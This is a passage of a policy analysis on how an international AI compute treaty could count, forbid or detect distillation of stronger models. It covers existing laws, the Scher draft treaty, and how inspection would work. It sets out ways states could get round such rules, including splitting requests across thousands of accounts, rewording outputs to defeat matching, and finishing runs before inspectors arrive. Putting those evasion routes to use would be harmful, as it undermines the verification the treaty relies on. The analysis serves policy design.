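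Huang and colleagues also used some of the answers to fine-tune a general-purpose Qwen model. The model's scores on two tests of general helpfulness rose from 82% to 88% and from 77% to 87%. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, stayed at about 10%, and its score on a Chinese test of factual accuracy fell from 69% to 63%. The training material was all maths, so there was little reason to expect it to teach facts. But a state working from an archive couldn't get the missing material, and these results suggest that such gaps would remain.

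A model with all these weaknesses can still be useful to a government. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese models built partly by distilling Western ones are already in military and public-security use. For tasks such as sorting documents or translating intercepted messages, a state may not care much whether its model is four months or a year behind.

### Following without overtaking

Some Chinese researchers and executives have worried about depending on American models for reasons unrelated to access restrictions. Huang and colleagues wrote that relying on distillation creates a "dependency cycle" in which researchers copy instead of finding new methods. Earlier in 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

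Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has acted on a similar view. In July 2026 he told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, though it has other income to fall back on. His motives may have been mixed, since The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House, and ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023. Still, if a company with ByteDance's resources falls behind without distillation, a state with far fewer chips probably would too.

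This dependence matters most if the leading country slows down. The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier who can sometimes move faster than the boat but can't overtake it, so if the American companies slowed, the Chinese ones would too. AI Under Heaven similarly says an American slowdown "may be no bad thing" while Chinese companies feel pressure to copy. Scher and colleagues, however, think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Chinese companies would then continue towards superintelligence.

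Both views could be partly right. Chinese developers would probably slow down after catching up, because they would have no stronger model to learn from. But R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher model's reasoning traces, and ByteDance is deliberately building up its own methods. The water-skier comparison is more useful for explaining how Chinese companies have kept up with so few chips than for predicting what they would do with nobody ahead of them.

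AI Under Heaven argues that if a Chinese laboratory distilled a system that could improve itself, Beijing would never need to copy American models again. Chinese researchers quoted in the Hindustan Times article doubt this, because such a system may depend on infrastructure that distillers will not have. A training cap would strengthen their objection, since a model that designs better training runs is of limited use to a state that is not allowed to carry them out. But under a cap on single runs, the state could still use the model to look for methods that need less computing. For a capped state, the ability to find such methods would be the most valuable skill to copy before access closed.

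### What an offer of access is worth

Agreements could also offer access as a reward. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join. Distillation would weaken this incentive by improving what a state could expect to have if it refused.

In the illustration, after a year under a one-sided cap, the frontier is three doublings of task length ahead of a student that never improves. An offer of access to the best model is therefore worth three doublings to a state with no other source of progress. If the state expects secret distillation to keep it within one doubling of the frontier, the offer adds only one. If it thinks secret distillation has an even chance of working and would otherwise gain it nothing, the offer adds two on average. Counting each doubling as equally valuable is arbitrary, but by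 any sensible measure the offer is worth less the more confident the state is that it can distil secretly.

If a state took the threat of penalties seriously, it would expect to gain less from distillation and should value licensed access more. Better defences have the same effect. In July 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and export restrictions would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose covert distillation crossed into theft, according to The Straits Times.

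A provider would probably offer access on condition that nobody trained a model on the outputs, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already do with some exceptions. A state that wanted AI for its hospitals and tax offices, and had no laboratory able to use the outputs, would lose little by agreeing. A state with strong laboratories would give up much more, because it could otherwise use the outputs to train its own models. The offer would therefore be least attractive to the states best able to distil, which are the ones a cap most needs to include.

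A distilled model that runs on a state's own chips also has an advantage over licensed access, because the provider can't withdraw it. A defence ministry would not want to depend on a rival's servers, so a licence to use a better model would not replace the distilled models that the Jamestown Foundation describes. To make the licence attractive, a provider might have to guarantee access for several years, which would weaken its main means of punishing a state that broke the condition.

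Anthropic may be giving up 5 to 7% of its revenue through its measures against distillation, according to the Hindustan Times article, and licensed customers could replace some of that. But the state could train a model on any answer it collected through its legitimate accounts, so the provider would have to rely on the state's promise not to, or on some way of checking that promise.

A state that expects to lose access has a strong reason to collect as many model outputs as it can beforehand. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, it could collect almost 90 million more with a month's notice. Negotiators who announced a cut-off date in advance could therefore enlarge the stock that the cut-off was supposed to limit.

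## How could an agreement count, forbid or detect distillation?

Several laws already count some of the computing used in distillation, but their thresholds are far too high to affect a typical distillation run. A ban could cover runs of any size, but inspectors would have few ways to detect violations. The easiest duties to enforce would fall on companies that sell access to teacher models, but they would not affect distillation from models whose weights are already public.

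Training a 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek's 800,000 traces takes roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, would finish the run in under 18 hours. Renting them would cost between $550 and $850, at two or three dollars an hour for each chip.

### Existing rules in Europe, California and New York

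European, Californian and New York rules use training FLOP to decide which developers must document their models and report on safety. They don't cap training, but their drafters had to define which computation counts towards a model's total, and treaty negotiators would have to do the same.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the EU's AI Act to mean that a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP, which is typical for a model with a billion parameters. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" and gives its provider heavier duties. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

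Under the EU guidelines, a developer's total must include all computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as computing that counts. A teacher model's answers should qualify as synthetic data, so the total would include the computing used to write them, but apparently not the computing used to train the teacher.

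The Commission also had to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, with the modifier as its provider. The test is whether the modification makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission expects such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A token takes as much computing in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so the rule in effect limits the amount of training text. If a base model was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, a distiller would have to train it on another 6 trillion, about 1,400 times the size of DeepSeek's dataset, before the result counted as new.

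If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model poses a systemic risk. The lower threshold is still 33 times the size of the test run. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold. It also describes institutions quickly changing what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them with modest datasets and far less computing.

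Under an exception in the guidelines, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A regulator could use this exception to cover a distilled model whose training compute looked misleadingly small.

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that a developer applies to an earlier model, according to the statute's text as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A student's total therefore includes its base model's. If the base took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the test run adds less than a thirtieth of one per cent to that, and the student remains far below the threshold.

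New York's legislators tried to cover distillation by name in the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. The act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to models made from them by "knowledge distillation" if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives the act's definition of distillation as a supervised learning technique in which "a larger artificial intelligence model or its output" trains "a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities".

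At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, $5 million buys 6 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is thousands of times what the test run used, and more than the draft treaty would allow for training any model from scratch. The definition also had gaps that a treaty should avoid. It would not cover a student larger than its teacher, and it might not cover a student trained by reinforcement learning on a teacher's grades, since that isn't supervised learning.

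The text that takes effect on 1 January 2027 no longer mentions distillation. The governor signed the original on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended Act became law on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the distillation clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning still count towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so further training could in principle push a model over it. But a small model would no longer count as a frontier model just because it was distilled from GPT-6 Astra.

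### Distillation under the draft treaty

The articles of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues don't mention distillation, but several would affect it. The treaty defines a "training run" as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This covers the student's training but not the teacher's generation of answers, which leaves the teacher's parameters unchanged. The European rule is stricter on this point.

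Besides capping further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, the draft treaty sets rules for any training run above 10²² FLOP. A state would have to hand over all the training code and data for supervised review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could therefore forbid distillation in these runs by leaving it off the list, without amending the treaty.

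The draft also bans research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Distillation doesn't fit that description well, since developers use it mainly to make models cheaper to run, and its standard methods are already public. The ban might cover a new method that made distillation much more efficient.

The test run is a tenth of the 10²² FLOP at which approval and data review begin. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold partly because models trained with that much computing have so far appeared harmless. This is reasonable for a model trained from scratch, but a student fine-tuned with 10²¹ FLOP may start from a base model that took 3,500 times as much computing to train. The draft accounts for this difference in its upper limits but not in its monitoring threshold. It does warn that innovations making much better use of fine-tuning "would pose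 a major risk to the agreement".

The draft applies its limit to each run and doesn't specify whether compute from successive runs on one model is added together. If it isn't, a developer could fine-tune a downloaded model ten times at 9 × 10²² FLOP each time and stay within the rules. California's cumulative wording would prevent this.

### Adding the teacher's computing to the student's total

Negotiators could count some of the teacher's computing toward the student's total. The European version, which adds only the computing the teacher used to write the answers, would raise the test run's total to between 1.4 × 10²¹ and 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, based on the earlier estimates for DeepSeek's traces. At the higher figure, the run would be subject to monitoring under the draft treaty but would remain far below the treaty's limits. A developer who buys answers from a closed model can't know how much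 computing went into them, so the provider would have to report it.

Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would have a much larger effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their cap on new models. Every model trained on R1's answers would then exceed the cap, including the Stanford group's s1.1, which learned from only 1,000 of them. The rule would add the same amount of compute whether a student learned from a thousand answers or a billion. In practice, this would ban training on the outputs of any model above the cap.

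It seems fairer to count only a share of the teacher's training compute towards each student, in proportion to the tokens the student trains on. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and writes 10¹⁵ tokens before its provider retires it. A student that trains on 4 billion of those tokens would have 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP added to its total, which is 4% of the test run. Counting by share therefore makes almost no difference, whereas counting all of the teacher's training compute forbids almost everything. The teacher is trained once but can benefit any number of students, and no way of dividing up its compute reflects how much each student learned.

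Either method would also need a rule for models that learn indirectly, from AI-written text on the web or from another laboratory's student model. A strict count would require tracing that learning back to models whose developers never published their training totals.

### A lower cap on further training

The draft treaty has a separate, lower cap on further training, and the test run uses 1% of it. Negotiators would have to lower the cap a hundredfold to forbid the run. Even then, the cap would allow s1's training, which took about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one-fortieth of the test run.

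A cap set that low would also catch many users who aren't distilling anything. A hospital might use 10²¹ FLOP to train a downloaded model on its medical records. A FLOP limit would apply equally to that run and to one that copies a rival's model, because training on the same amount of text takes the same computation whether a person or a model wrote it.

A cap around the draft's level is still useful against larger projects. It would limit the reinforcement learning that lets a student go beyond its teacher, and stop a state from training on all of a very large archive of collected answers. But a developer could do a lot below the reporting threshold. With just under 10²² FLOP, it could train the larger DeepSeek-V4 model on about 34 billion tokens, more than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

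The draft also requires monitoring for any cluster with more memory than sixteen H100s, which have a total of 1,280 gigabytes. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, like that version of DeepSeek-V4, takes up 1,600 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, and training needs more space for working data. A developer could move parts of the model in and out of slower storage, but the run would take much longer. The memory limit may therefore do more than the FLOP limit to keep distillation into the largest open models inside monitored buildings, though a 32-billion-parameter student would easily fit on a cluster below the limit.

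### A ban on training with a stronger model's outputs

A ban on training with outputs from any model above the cap wouldn't depend on the student's training FLOP, so it would cover both the test run and s1. New York's abandoned clause is the closest precedent, although it imposed reporting duties and had a high cost floor. Cooley describes the clause as covering any model distilled from a "frontier model". A distilled model then counted as a frontier model, so the clause would also have covered that model's students. Without this feature, a developer could breach the ban once to train a student below the cap, then lawfully distil that student into others.

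The hardest part would be deciding what counts as training on a model's outputs. A ban on training with any AI-written text would make most new base models illegal, while a ban on only deliberate collection would require proof of intent. Negotiators could instead apply the ban only above a certain share of the training data, but a thousand well-chosen examples are a tiny share of any model's training text. The agreement would need separate wording for a teacher model's grades and for notes like those Ozdayi and Wadhwa gave to weaker models. The draft treaty leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting.

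A ban on distillation would also make existing AI more expensive, because companies could no longer distil their own large models into cheaper ones. A treaty that let people keep using current models would have little reason to prevent that. Exempting a company's own models would be sensible, but it would favour countries whose companies already have strong models. A state that was subject to the cap and had no strong models would probably object, since it would be giving up distillation from strong models while its rivals could continue.

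### A duty on providers to verify their users

An agreement could instead require governments to make their AI companies check who their customers are. Scher and colleagues mention in their notes that parties to the treaty could, if necessary, bar non-member countries from using AI models through APIs. This would put pressure on a state that refused to join, but it wouldn't stop a member that had accepted a cap from distilling another member's models.

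Identity checks alone would miss the test run. If a lab spread its 800,000 requests over 25,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's first campaign, each account would send only 32. A provider would have to work out which accounts acted together and who was behind them. The duty would also have to cover resellers and cloud platforms, or a verified customer could pass the answers on.

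This rule has an advantage over the others because only a few companies sell access to the strongest closed models, and they keep records, whereas thousands of groups could carry out a 10²¹ FLOP run. An inspector who could examine several providers' records might link accounts across companies, which the companies are reluctant to do themselves because of antitrust law. A neutral body could also check the records behind the distillation allegations, which so far only the accusers have seen. The draft treaty's arrangements for reviewing training data could serve as a model, since they require logs of who looked at the data and forbid inspectors from taking it away.

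The burden would fall mostly on honest customers, whose conversations an international body could inspect. The duty would also not cover open-weight teachers. For those, an agreement could at most forbid publishing the weights of new models above the cap.

| Rule | Effect on a run of about 10²¹ FLOP | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher's computing for writing the answers | Total of 1.4 × 10²¹ to 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, so at most it needs approval | Answers of unknown computing cost |
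| Add the teacher's own training | Over the cap if the teacher is R1 | Hide where the answers came from |
| Draft treaty's cap on further training (10²³ FLOP) | Allowed, at 1% of the limit | None needed |
| Ban on outputs from models above the cap | Forbidden at any size | Hide or reword the answers, or distil from a student |
| Duty on providers to verify users | Harder if the teacher is closed | Open-weight teachers, bought conversations |

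### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest thing to inspect, but inspecting them reveals little about distillation. Under the draft treaty's timetable, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and clusters of more than 100 by day 100. Registering clusters just above sixteen chips would take about two years, and smaller clusters could stay outside monitored facilities permanently.

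In a monitored building, inspectors could use cameras, power readings and network measurements to tell what the chips were doing. They could probably recognise the student's training, because training currently needs much faster connections between chips than answering requests does. The teacher's role would be harder to detect. Writing reasoning traces for a student looks the same from outside as answering customers, and the draft treaty lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check what an existing one is being used for.

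Training data would reveal much more. For a declared run, inspectors could read the dataset and repeat part of the training to confirm that the developer had used it. They could also search the dataset for a closed model's answers. If the provider had kept its past answers, it could give inspectors a short code computed from each passage, and software could find passages in the dataset with the same codes. A long exact match would be far stronger evidence than a similar style. But the distiller could defeat this search by rewording or translating the answers, and the provider would have to store an enormous amount of text. Under the draft treaty, none of this would apply to the test run, because data review starts at 10²² FLOP.

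Inspectors could also test the finished model, and the draft treaty's technical body could require such tests for models from declared runs. A model much more capable than others trained with similar computing would deserve a closer look. However, honest developers also get very different capability from similar computing, as the gap between GPT-OSS-120B and the Qwen model from the month before showed. Watermarks that survived training would be more specific evidence of distillation, if the provider had embedded any and would share the key.

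Caps count FLOP because a new model's abilities are hard to predict. But with distillation the teacher already exists, so regulators can test it to get a rough idea of what a student might learn. They could restrict distillation from particular teachers, such as those that are good at developing cyberattacks, regardless of how much FLOP the student's training uses. This would be less reliable for students that then get a lot of reinforcement learning, which can take them beyond the teacher.

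To detect undeclared runs, the treaty would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise visits. A distillation run that a few people could manage is less likely to produce a whistleblower than a project with hundreds of staff. A government would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but sixteen chips would finish the test run in less time, and the student's weights, at about 64 gigabytes, would fit on a memory stick. A visit would also need the consensus of a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

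Arms-control negotiators have sometimes left out activities they couldn't verify. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty didn't cover underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect. An AI agreement could exempt small distillation runs and lower its main compute cap to compensate. If distillation let a developer reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute, which is within the range Epoch AI guessed, the cap would have to be 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to limit capability as much as a 10²⁴ FLOP cap would without distillation. The lower cap would help with models trained after the agreement, but not with student models built on base models that people had already downloaded.

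### What China was willing to discuss

Any of these rules would need China's consent, and the only reported talks on the subject give a limited idea of its position. At the Chengdu meetings in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation and were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but committed to nothing concrete, according to one US official. US Commerce Department officials had warned them that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to such theft, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters, whose report The Straits Times carried. China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to Reuters.

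China seems unlikely to agree to a ban on training with the outputs of American models, because its government regards the technique as ordinary. The opening on theft is more promising, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also made theft the condition for the sanctions he threatened that month. But American law probably doesn't treat distillation in itself as theft, so China could promise to act against theft and still have to do very little about distillation.

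An agreement would be clearer if it instead named the prohibited conduct, for example by requiring each state to punish companies that open accounts under false identities, use stolen API keys or set up disguised resellers to collect a foreign model's outputs. China could accept this without giving up its view that distillation is legitimate, and much of the evidence would come from providers' records. This would make large distillation campaigns against closed models riskier, but a Chinese company could still lawfully distil GPT-OSS-120B, or train on answers it had collected before the agreement.
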